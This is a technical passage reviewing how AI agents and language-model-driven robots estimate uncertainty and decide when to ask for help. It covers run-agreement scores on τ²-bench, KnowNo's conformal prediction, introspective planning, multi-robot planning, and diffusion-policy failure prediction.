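Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, studied complete runs rather than single calls. They tested five models on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, set in an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another language model played the customer. For each task, they recorded a first run in which the agent always picked the most likely token, then three runs with random sampling. They tested how well each score predicted whether the first run had succeeded.

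One of their scores measures agreement between the sets of actions in two runs. If S is the set of actions in the first run and Sⱼ the set in sampled run j, the score is the average over the samples of

|S ∩ Sⱼ| / |S ∪ Sⱼ|

An action here means the name of a tool or a message to the user. Suppose the first run lists the invoices, moves them and sends the user a message, while another run searches for the invoices instead of listing them. The two runs share two of their four distinct actions, so their agreement is 0.5. The score does not count tool arguments, so a run that moves December's invoices by mistake can agree perfectly with a correct one.

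Judged outcome agreement is an example of outcome-based equivalence. A language model compares the first run with each sampled run and decides whether both reached the same task-relevant outcome. The score is the share of sampled runs judged to have reached the same outcome as the first. The judge is instructed to ignore retries, harmless lookups and differences in wording, but to count runs as different if they changed different things. It isn't given the hidden success criteria. With three sampled runs, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many tasks receive the same score.

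The next table compares these scores with three other kinds.

| Kind of score | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's verdict on its own run | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Judged outcome agreement | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

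The averages are somewhat too high because Bouchard and Chauhan took the best-performing score of each kind for every pairing of model and dataset, which nobody could have known in advance. This favours kinds with many versions, and there were at least a dozen token scores and four ways to compare actions, but only one judged score. Action agreement's lead over the model's own verdict is too small to settle which is better, and the verdict needs one extra model call and no extra runs.

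### Scores that change sign

No score was reliable across all models and tasks. Judged outcome agreement had an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but only 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on the phone company's tasks, which is worse than guessing. Agreement between action sets had an AUROC of 0.85 for MiniMax-M3 on the phone company's tasks but only 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks.

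Token probabilities were even less stable, because an agent has a score for every step and needs a rule to combine them. For Qwen3.5-9B on the phone company's tasks, averaging sequence likelihood over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first step gave 0.228. For GPT-4o-mini, using the least certain step, after correcting for length, gave 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the phone company's. An agent that used this last rule to defer on the phone company's tasks would have kept a worse selection of runs than one that deferred at random.

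Of 240 combinations of model, dataset, token score and rule, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Only 21 were clearly below it after allowing for sampling error, so many of the 91 results may be noise. Still, anyone using a token score for whole runs should first check it on the same model and the same kind of task.

### When agreement means repeated failure

When an agent usually fails, a failed run can agree with the agent's other runs more often than a successful run does. On the customer-service tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% in which only one succeeded, and 40% in which both failed. Failed runs are fairly varied, but they agree with each other more often than with successful runs.

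If the first run on a task succeeds and each further run succeeds with probability s, the average figures above give an expected agreement of 0.95s + 0.22(1 − s). For a task on which every run fails, the expected agreement is 0.40, so the successful run has the higher expected agreement only if s is above about 25%. If the agent succeeds one time in ten, a successful first run has an expected agreement of 0.29, and the score ranks it below a run on a task that the agent never solves.

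GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of the phone company's tasks, which may explain its AUROC of 0.342. Qwen2.5-7B similarly failed all four runs on 31 of the 50 airline tasks. Anyone who plans to use agreement to decide when an agent should defer therefore first needs at least a rough idea of how often the agent succeeds.

### How accurate the judge was

Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final databases in the airline and shop tasks. Two runs should count as equivalent if both reached the correct database, but not if only one did. On 1,365 such pairs, 88% of those the judge labelled equivalent were equivalent (precision), and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs (recall).

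These figures imply nearly two wrong merges for every wrong split, and wrong merges are the more dangerous error. By contrast, the judge Bouchard and colleagues used for generated code mostly made wrong splits.

The check could not cover pairs in which both runs failed, because two wrong databases may be wrong in different ways. Such pairs made up 46% of all pairs in the customer-service tasks, and they matter most when agreement reflects repeated failure. The check also did not cover what the agents told their customers. Replacing the judge with a larger model from the same family changed the decision on 9% of the airline pairs and moved the AUROC by at most 0.062, so the airline results do not depend on the smaller judge's particular mistakes.

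### One step compared with a whole run

Sampling only the next action at each step takes less computation than rerunning a whole task several times. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks. At each of 647 points in the recorded runs, they kept the history fixed and sampled five next actions without carrying them out. Agreement between these samples and the recorded actions predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

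Comparing this with the 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B would be unfair. For GPT-4o-mini on the same tasks, the best agreement score over whole runs was 0.647, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.461 to 0.810. Only 12 of its 50 runs succeeded. The experiment is consistent with an advantage for whole runs but is too small to establish one.

There is good reason to expect such an advantage, because small doubts that are hard to see in any one step can become visible over a complete run. The sampled next actions matched the recorded ones by name 92% of the time, so each step looked stable. But the runs had about 13 steps, and if each step matched independently with that probability, only 34% of repeated runs would follow the same full sequence.

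High uncertainty at one step can mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would be equally good. Oh and colleagues describe this ambiguity as an open problem for agents. Comparing the final outcomes of complete runs also helps to separate the two cases. If one sample lists the files and another searches for them, the next actions disagree, but both runs may archive the right invoices.

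A single tool call offers neither advantage, because the format has already removed most of the harmless variation and there are no later steps to reveal the consequences of a choice. Sequence likelihood works fairly well on single calls because one number covers one decision, whereas a run requires a rule for combining many numbers. Agreement across runs succeeds partly because competing methods have this weakness. Its average AUROC of about 0.70 is still below the 0.76 that sequence likelihood reached on single calls, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

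### Run length, labels and stronger models

Agreement may partly measure task difficulty. Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked the customer-service runs by their number of turns, counting shorter runs as more likely to succeed. The AUROCs they report for turn count average 0.66, compared with 0.68 for judged outcome agreement. On the airline tasks alone, the averages are 0.71 for turn count and 0.69 for judged agreement. In its strongest case, judged agreement did much better than turn count, at 0.868 against 0.70, but on average it did only slightly better, despite requiring three extra runs and a judge.

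Run length does not always help predict success either. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-4o-mini's successful runs were longer than its failures. The researchers did not test whether agreement still predicts success among runs of equal length, so it is unclear how much agreement adds beyond length. Lin and colleagues also found that a simple baseline using position within the run helped on one task and misled on another.

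The labels are imperfect as well. For some shop tasks, a language model judged whether the agent had met the requirements, and that model came from the same developer as two of the agents and the simulated customer. In some airline tasks, the correct response is to change nothing, as Zhu and colleagues had noted of the original τ-bench. Runs that change nothing are likely to agree, so these tasks could make agreement look more informative than it would be in tasks that require action.

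Small samples also make the results less certain. Eight of the twenty pairings of model and dataset had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the model's own verdict for all five models, but the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. The simulated customer also behaved differently from run to run, which caused some of the disagreement.

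None of the models in either study was among the strongest of its time. Mehta provides some evidence on more capable ones, from 8,000 runs on questions that require facts from several documents. The best agreement score for each model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models other than Gemini were compared on 100 of the questions, agreement clearly outperformed stated confidence, which was close to guessing.

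Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, but agreement between its runs was the least useful for judging whether its answer was right. Mehta found that 61% of its errors came on questions where its runs followed nearly the same path, compared with 25% for Llama. The link between Claude's consistency and its accuracy disappeared once Mehta controlled for question difficulty. This fits the earlier evidence that consistent errors make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

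For three of the models, Mehta nevertheless raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87–88%, by accepting an answer only if three runs agreed. Under this rule, the agent answered 54–62% of questions. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one point. Taking a majority vote instead of deferring gained at most two points for any model, so disagreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to defer than for choosing an answer.

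As in the airline experiment, a single step was a weak predictor of the final result. Agreement between runs at the second step had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60.

### Uncertainty that falls as the agent learns

Most rules for combining the steps of a run assume that uncertainty only spreads from one step to the next. Oh and colleagues argue that this misses what makes an agent different from a model answering a question, namely that it can look things up and ask. Their formula for the total uncertainty of a run with T steps is

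U(run) = U(request) + Σ [ U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ) ]

The sum covers all T steps, and each term depends on what came before. If U is entropy, no term can be negative, so every extra step adds to the total or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose again that the user probably means the invoices' printed date (80%) but may mean their arrival date (20%), so the agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the request. The agent asks which date the user means, and the user replies. A simple sum adds another 0.72 bits because the agent could not predict the reply, so the total is 1.44 bits, even though the reply has removed all doubt about the date and left the agent better able to act.

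Oh and colleagues propose using a classifier to decide whether the agent has sought information and based its action on evidence. If it has, they subtract from the total the amount of information that the new observation provides about the original request. Otherwise, they add the step's uncertainty as before. In the example, the reply provides 0.72 bits of information, which brings the total back to zero.

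Their measurements support the diagnosis. When they averaged action uncertainty over each run, the curves for successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart. On the phone company's tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs. An agent can become surer of its next action because it has learned what the user wants or because it has committed to a mistake.

The proposed correction is a prototype. Its main quantity is the information shared between two long texts, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is notoriously difficult to measure, and the classifier can also make mistakes. The correction counts any information about the request, including answers that would not change what the agent does.

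### Before the call or after the run

All these scores come from recorded outputs, and no agent used them to decide whether to defer. This limitation is modest for single calls, because an agent could compute the same sequence likelihood or entropy after writing a call and stop before running it.

Scores for whole runs come too late to prevent a mistake. Bouchard and Chauhan computed all of them after the agent's last action, when it would already have moved the invoices or cancelled a customer's flight. Even the model's verdict on its own run, which needs no further runs, covers a transcript that includes the final action. A low score can still prompt a person to check the result.

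An agent could rehearse a task several times in a sandbox and compare the outcomes to decide whether to act on the real system or ask for help. This would take several times as much computation as a single run, and the rehearsals would have to simulate any people involved, whose answers the agent doesn't know. Rehearsal is feasible for an action that depends only on files or a database, such as archiving invoices. In a conversation with a customer, it is more practical to score each tool call before it runs or to ask the customer directly.

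## Trials with robots that plan in language and ask for help

Robotics researchers have gone beyond recorded outputs to run trials in which a calibrated score determines, during the task, whether the robot acts or asks for help. The original system is KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). A language model chooses a sentence describing each step, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and separate software turns it into movement. KnowNo measures uncertainty about the sentence but not about the movement.

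### Planning as a multiple-choice question

At each step, KnowNo goes through the same procedure:

1. The model reads a description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples. It then writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model picks one option by its letter. The probabilities it gives to the five letters are the options' scores.
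4. The program drops every option with a score below a cut-off.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the options that remain. The person stops the robot if the right option is missing, or supplies the action if the right answer is "not listed".

In the paper's main example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other three options 0.15 between them. With a cut-off of 0.30, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. With a cut-off of 0.40, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

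KnowNo asks the language model for options that differ in meaning, so it doesn't have to group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Ren and colleagues credit Kuhn and colleagues' work on semantic entropy as a partial inspiration. KnowNo needs only one call to list the options and one to score them, instead of many samples. This shortcut depends on the model following its instructions, because no later step checks whether two options differ in meaning.

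Scoring letters also avoids the effect of length on sequence likelihood. Ren and colleagues tested this in a simulation where requests had unusual names for objects ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague positions ("next to the bowl") or vague numbers ("a few blocks"). With the same target success rate, the robot asked for help on 18% of requests with unusual names when it scored letters and 32% when it scored whole sentences. The rates were 69% and 82% for vague positions, and 79% and 100% for vague numbers. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not improve the results.

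### Where the cut-off comes from

KnowNo sets its cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to build sets of options that contain a right one with a chosen probability. The calibration set has N = 400 tasks, and a person has marked the right option in each. For every task, the method computes s, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the right option, so a large s means the model gave that option little support.

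Suppose the user accepts an error rate ε of 15%. The method sorts the 400 values of s from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = ⌈340.85⌉ = 341

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 341st smallest value is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

The proof uses a new task from the same source as the 400. If there are no ties, its value of s is equally likely to be in any of the 401 positions when all the values are sorted from smallest to largest. The right option passes the cut-off exactly when the new value is in one of the first 341 positions, which has a probability of 341/401, or 85.04%. Using the 340th smallest value as the cut-off would give 84.8%, just short of the target.

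If the right option remains, the robot takes it, either because no other option is left or because a person picks it. The robot therefore completes at least 85% of tasks, as long as people answer correctly and the movements succeed.

The argument holds even when the model's scores are poor. Poor scores lower the cut-off, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. In tests on kitchen tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E. It still had the right plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

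If the scores are true probabilities, no other method with the same guarantee produces smaller sets on average. But smaller sets do not always mean fewer questions, since the robot asks one question whether the set has two options or four. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

### Correcting for a single calibration set

The 85% is an average over calibration sets as well as over tasks, but a developer usually collects one set and keeps it. For any one set of 400, the true probability that the right option survives will be somewhat above or below 85%. This probability follows a beta distribution with parameters 341 and 60, so nearly half of all calibration sets would give less than 85%, and the worst 1% would give less than about 81%.

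In KnowNo, Ren and colleagues correct for this by tightening the error allowance until the chance of drawing a calibration set that falls short of the target is 1%. For a target of 85%, this means using the 357th smallest value instead of the 341st, which corresponds to an error allowance of about 11%. This lowers the cut-off, so the robot asks more questions. A larger calibration set would need a smaller correction, but people have to label it. Labelling 400 tasks took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

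### One guarantee for many steps

A guarantee of 85% at each step would be too weak for a long task. If errors at five steps were independent, all five sets would contain the right option only 44% of the time. In practice the steps depend on one another, and Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which calibration is good at every step but not over the whole run. The counting argument also fails if each step counts as a separate case, because the robot's action at one step changes what it faces at the next.

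KnowNo instead treats the whole sequence as one case, whose score is the lowest that the right option receives at any step. If the right options in a five-step task score 0.90, 0.80, 0.35, 0.95 and 0.70, the sequence scores 0.35. The method computes this score for 400 such sequences and finds the cut-off as before. The robot can then apply the cut-off at each step without knowing the later ones. In at least 85% of new tasks, the right option is kept at every step, because if the lowest score in a sequence reaches the cut-off, all the others do too.

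The calibration sequences assume that the robot took the right action at each earlier step. A new run matches them as long as the right option is kept at each step, because the robot then takes the right action, either alone or with help. If the right option is dropped, the run may reach situations that the calibration tasks never covered, but it already counts as a failure under the guarantee. The drawback is that longer tasks tend to have a lower cut-off and more questions, because the weakest step determines a task's score.

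### Two equally good drinks

The description so far assumes that each step has one right option. To allow for several, Ren and colleagues mark all the acceptable options in each calibration task and compute s from the one with the highest score. The counting argument then guarantees, with the chosen probability, that the set contains at least one acceptable option.

When a task has several steps, the person who helps must also choose the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, so KnowNo lists the options by score and asks the person to take the first acceptable one. Suppose the robot has to pick up three blocks in any order. The calibration sequence follows the order the model prefers. If the person picks a different order, that is also correct, but the robot may then face situations that the calibration set does not represent.

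The guarantee does not prevent needless questions. Suppose the user asks for a soda, and the model gives the Coke 0.45, the Sprite 0.40 and the other three options 0.15 in total. With a cut-off of 0.30, both drinks remain, so the robot asks which to bring. If the user would be equally happy with either, the answer has no value. KnowNo's first step only requires the options to differ in meaning, so it can produce options that are equivalent to the user.

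In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for something to drink, and a Red Bull, a Pepsi and a bottled tea were all acceptable. KnowNo kept only the tea and did not ask, because the model happened to favour it rather than because any of the three would do. Such a preference can also suppress a useful question. In another example, the user wanted a soda put in the drawer but did not say which drawer, and KnowNo chose the top one without asking. The user did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias.

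Merging options by outcome would combine the two sodas into one option, "Bring a soda", with a score of 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. No other option would reach 0.30, so the robot would bring either drink without asking.

The cut-off would then need recalibration, because 0.30 came from the scores of separate options. Merging raises the score of the right answer in many calibration tasks, so the 341st smallest value of s falls and the cut-off rises, perhaps to 0.50. If the merging were perfect, the guarantee would still hold with the old cut-off, because the right group would score at least as much as its best member did before. But the old cut-off would cause needless questions, because merging also raises the scores of wrong options. Two equivalent wrong options with scores of 0.20 each would be dropped separately, but together they would score 0.40 and be kept.

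Imperfect merging can break the guarantee. If the user wants the Coke, the merged option still scores 0.85, but the robot may bring the Sprite. To account for this, researchers would have to merge options the same way in all 400 calibration tasks and check which action the robot would take from each group. Ren and colleagues did not merge options by outcome in their trials, so it is unknown how many questions doing so would save.

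In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried another way to handle multiple valid options. Their model scored every possible subset of the options (32 subsets for five options) on whether it was the complete list of valid ones. The resulting sets were too conservative, and the method did worse than ordinary conformal prediction.

### Trials in simulation and on real robots

In Ren and colleagues' simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. They ran each method for 200 trials on each of three kinds of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their total exceeds a chosen level. It treats the scores as true probabilities, and its success rate was not consistently close to the target. At some success rates, KnowNo needed as much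 as 24% less help.

Another competing method took its scores from 20 differently worded prompts. It also did well at some settings, but it needed 20 times the computation and sometimes gave the right option no votes. Asking the model whether it was certain also worked well at some success rates, but that method has no setting for choosing the rate.

The researchers then tested two real robots. One arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, most of which the instructions left out. They ran 50 trials of this multi-step task for each method. The other robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen, one step at a time. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted Simple Set to plan as accurately as KnowNo in simulation.

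| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task success | Help rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, and KnowNo asked fewer questions than Simple Set for about the same result. The 74% success rate is close to the 75% target, but with only 50 trials the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 84%, so the match is weak evidence for the guarantee. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the trials, which was hard to avoid because the robot could not have known most of the person's tastes.

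### What the guarantee assumes

In the trials, the researchers assumed that the person helping the robot would answer correctly. A user who misreads the options or answers carelessly would lower the success rate, and conformal prediction does not account for such mistakes.

The text description of the scene must be correct as well. If the vision software mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, the model can be confident and wrong, and changing the cut-off won't correct the description. The robot must also be able to carry out the step it has chosen. In the kitchen trials, about 86% of movements succeeded, so although 87% of plans were right, only 76% of tasks succeeded.

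The guarantee applies only when new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks, so it no longer applies if conditions change. Even when conditions stay the same, it holds only on average over the mix of tasks. If one request in ten is rare, a robot that succeeds on 92% of common requests and 22% of rare ones succeeds on 85% overall. If the rare requests are also the dangerous ones, the robot fails on 78% of dangerous requests despite that average.

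### Needless questions and overconfident actions

Liang and colleagues added two measures because a help rate does not show whether the robot asked at the right times. The over-ask rate is how often the robot asks for help on unambiguous tasks. The over-step rate is how often its choice is wrong or overconfident when it does not ask.

Their own method, introspective planning, has the model reason about a request before it chooses. To prepare, people mark the valid options in a set of example tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. For each new request, the program adds the explanations from the three most similar examples to the prompt. The method can then apply conformal prediction to the letter scores or have the model list the valid options itself. The researchers used 400 examples but found that about 100 were enough for satisfactory results.

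The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 written household tasks, some of which involved hazards such as putting metal in a microwave. The target success rate for conformal prediction was 85%, where success means that the robot's set included what the user wanted.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning, model lists the options |
|---|---|---|---|
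| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-step rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set lists exactly the valid options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo came close to its target but asked for help unnecessarily on half of the unambiguous tasks. When the model reasoned before choosing, its scores became more informative, which allowed a higher cut-off and removed most of these questions. A lower help rate is not always better, since the version in which the model listed the options had a higher help rate than the conformal version but never asked unnecessarily.

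The over-step rate shows a limit of the conformal guarantee. KnowNo succeeded at roughly the guaranteed rate, but about a third of its decisions to act alone were wrong or overconfident. Both can be true because the guarantee covers all tasks, including the many in which a person makes the choice. A user deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised needs to know how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask for help.

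If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, KnowNo's over-step rate of 35.3% gives acting an average loss of about 1.4, compared with 1 for asking. On average, KnowNo would have done better to ask even when it was sure. With the conformal version of introspective planning, the average loss from acting falls to about 0.9, so acting is slightly better than asking. A target success rate of 85% does not take account of how much worse a mistake is than a question.

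The version without conformal prediction had the best results, succeeding in 193 of 200 tasks. Liang and colleagues describe it as having no guarantee, and users cannot adjust it to reach a chosen success rate. Still, if nobody tuned the method on those tasks, a binomial calculation gives 99% confidence that its success rate on similar tasks is at least 92%. That is a stronger assurance than the 85% target of the conformal methods, though it also assumes that new tasks resemble the tested ones.

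Letting the model list the valid options accounted for much of the reduction in needless questions. Even without introspective planning, this gave an over-ask rate of 3.8% and a success rate of 82.5%. In Ren and colleagues' simulation with the older PaLM 2, the same kind of prompt had performed worst of all. The value of a calibrated cut-off therefore depends on how well the model can judge ambiguity without one.

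### Teams of robots

A team of four robots, each with ten possible actions, has 10,000 joint actions, which is too many to score at every step. Having a model propose a short list of joint actions takes less computation, but as teams grow, the list often contains no valid option.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, have the robots choose actions in turn. Each robot sees the choices already made and has its own set of options, so four robots with ten actions each need only 40 scores per step. The guarantee still applies to the whole team's mission. If a robot has more than one option left, the team can try choosing in a different order, and it asks a person only after a set number of attempts. The user can see which robot needs help, which a set of joint actions would not show. In the researchers' comparisons,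 the method required less computation and fewer questions than planning for the team as a whole, especially with larger teams. Like KnowNo, it assumes that the robots carry out their actions without error. It also assumes that the objects stay where they are.

Teams of robots create another kind of functional equivalence. If two identical robots stand side by side, either can fetch the apple while the other fetches the bottle. When they choose in turn, the first robot's choice settles the second's task, but the first still has two equally good options and may ask for help unnecessarily. Treating the two assignments as one option would avoid the unnecessary question.

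### Training the planner to ask less

The methods so far leave the language model unchanged. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to produce smaller sets of possible actions. The training penalises the model when both the right action and another action score above the cut-off. This penalty nearly disappears when the right action is below the cut-off, so the model first learns to choose correctly. The researchers recalculated the cut-off regularly because training changes the scores.

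One trial tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, as the planner for a robot on 400 missions in a simulated grid, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. The robot had six possible actions at each step. Before training, it asked for help at every step. Ordinary training reduced the help rate to 12.7%, and an added penalty reduced it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from making the planner more competent. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any help from 41.2% to 49.8%. The success rate was 98.7% with or without the penalty, well above the 95% target, so the robot was still asking for help more often than it needed to.

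The penalty applies to every action except the one marked as right, including any that would work equally well. If the robot can go around a box on either side, training on one route teaches it to prefer that route. This can reduce the number of questions the robot asks without grouping equivalent actions, because the probability no longer spreads over them. But the model may also learn to favour one option even where the user's preference matters.

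A robot can also respond to a large prediction set without asking for help. *CovNav* (2026) describes later work by KnowNo's developers in which a robot answering questions about its surroundings uses the size of the set to decide whether to explore further. *CovNav* itself uses conformal prediction to decide when a navigating robot should switch from a quick choice to slower reasoning. Neither exploration nor slower reasoning can resolve uncertainty about what the user wants.

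### Robots that go ahead when they should ask

KnowNo applies an explicit rule to the model's scores. Without such a rule, current models seldom ask for help. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a benchmark that pairs 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some instructions refer to a missing object or could mean several objects, while others are impossible, contradict themselves or depend on a sense the robot lacks. The benchmark counts both declining to act and asking a clarifying question as abstaining.

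Among six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 12.9%. More reasoning did not help the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 failed most often by picking one plausible object and proceeding as if the user had specified it.

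The models did worst on instructions that could refer to several objects, where they abstained only 2.6% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the benchmark includes requests such as "pick up the red bowl" in a scene with two red bowls. If the bowls are interchangeable, picking up either is the right response, but the benchmark does not record whether the user would care which one the robot chose.

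Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on only 33 of 1,246 instructions such as "move that over there", where nothing in the photograph or the conversation indicated what "that" or "there" meant. Functional equivalence can't explain the results for these instructions. When asked for objects that were not in the scene, GPT-5.4 abstained on 10% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 75%.

The wording of the prompt explains much of this behaviour. The standard prompt asked for a description of how the model would complete the task and did not mention abstaining. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added a list of situations in which the robot should abstain, along with examples. The abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could therefore recognise most of the problems when prompted to look for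 them. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The results do not show how often the revised prompts would stop a robot from carrying out a clear request.

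## Trials with learned robot control, where several movements are right

Many newer robots use a single neural network, called a policy, to turn camera images and joint positions into movements, whereas KnowNo leaves movement to separate software. The policy learns from demonstrations and usually generates a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, before processing new images and joint positions. Diffusion policies start each chunk from random noise and remove the noise in steps, so the same scene can produce different movements. Because movements vary continuously, two samples almost never match exactly, and there is no text or syntax tree to compare.

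### One obstacle, two safe paths

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup past a vase, and it learned from people who demonstrated going round either side. Half of its sampled movements pass 20 cm to the left of the vase and half pass 20 cm to the right, so their standard deviation is 20 cm. Both paths are safe, although their average goes through the vase. A second robot is in an unfamiliar scene, and its samples are spread evenly over the 40 cm between the two safe paths. Many of them would hit the vase, but their standard deviation is 11.5 cm. If the robots asked for help whenever the standard deviation exceeded 15 cm, the first would ask needlessly and the second would go ahead without asking.

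Entropy ranks the two robots correctly. With bins 5 cm wide, the first robot's samples fall into two bins (1 bit) and the second's into eight (3 bits). Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, prefer entropy to variance for this reason. They observe that the valid alternatives in robot tasks are usually distinct, such as passing left or right, or grasping from the side or from above.

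With entropy, the first robot still has 1 bit of uncertainty about a choice that makes no difference, and only grouping the paths by outcome would bring it to zero. Entropy also depends on the width of the bins. Halving the width would raise the second robot's entropy to 4 bits and leave the first's at 1.

### Calling a person when policies disagree

Much of this research comes from interactive imitation learning, in which a person takes over during a task and the robot learns from what they do. The person can watch and decide when to step in (human-gated learning), or the robot can call the person when a score crosses a threshold (robot-gated learning), which lets one person supervise several robots. The older score, ensemble disagreement, is the variance among the outputs of several policies trained on different samples of the demonstrations. It tends to be high in situations that the demonstrations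 did not cover.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a second score because a familiar situation, such as lowering a ring onto a peg, can still be difficult. This score is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal. The robot calls for help if either score exceeds its threshold. The person sets a budget for these calls, such as 1% of steps, and each threshold is then the value that only 1% of earlier steps exceeded. The budget controls how often the robot calls but, unlike a calibrated threshold, not how often it is wrong.

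On the ring task in simulation, a robot trained this way later succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 after human-gated training and 49 when the researchers left out either score. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with *ThriftyDAgger* and 5.1 with the next best method, and they called for help less often with *ThriftyDAgger*.

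These policies gave one movement per situation. Disagreement between ensemble members is a worse measure of uncertainty when policies can represent several movements. At the vase, one member may go left and another right, each following good demonstrations, and the variance is then as high as if neither had learned a good movement.

### Scoring a movement with the training loss

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, replaced disagreement with a score from a single diffusion policy. In training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε, and the network has to recover the noise from the mixture and the observation o. In its simplest form, the training loss is the average squared error:

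L(o, a) = E ‖ε − ε̂(o, √w · a + √(1 − w) · ε)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, and w sets how much of the movement is left in the mixture. While working, the robot generates a movement and computes the same loss for it, averaged over 512 random draws. If the loss is above the 99th percentile of losses on the training data, usually for two steps in a row, the robot calls an expert.

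The score depends on whether the chosen movement resembles the demonstrations for that situation, not on how much it differs from other samples. Movements that pass to the left and right of the vase should therefore both have a low loss, without having to be grouped. However, a movement with a low loss can still fail, because the loss only measures how familiar the movement is.

Lee and colleagues compared the score with an ensemble of five policies and with *ThriftyDAgger*, using diffusion policies for all three. The simulated tasks were stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block into position and plugging in a charger. The policies were trained enough to succeed about half the time, and each method had 100 runs per task. In each cell, the first figure is the share of failing runs in which the robot called for help, and the second is the share of successful runs in which it did not.

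| Task | Diffusion loss | Ensemble | *ThriftyDAgger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88%, 77% | 81%, 31% | 95%, 21% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83%, 92% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 2% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100%, 52% | 29%, 90% | 58%, 66% |
| Plugging | 68%, 82% | 22%, 27% | 26%, 31% |

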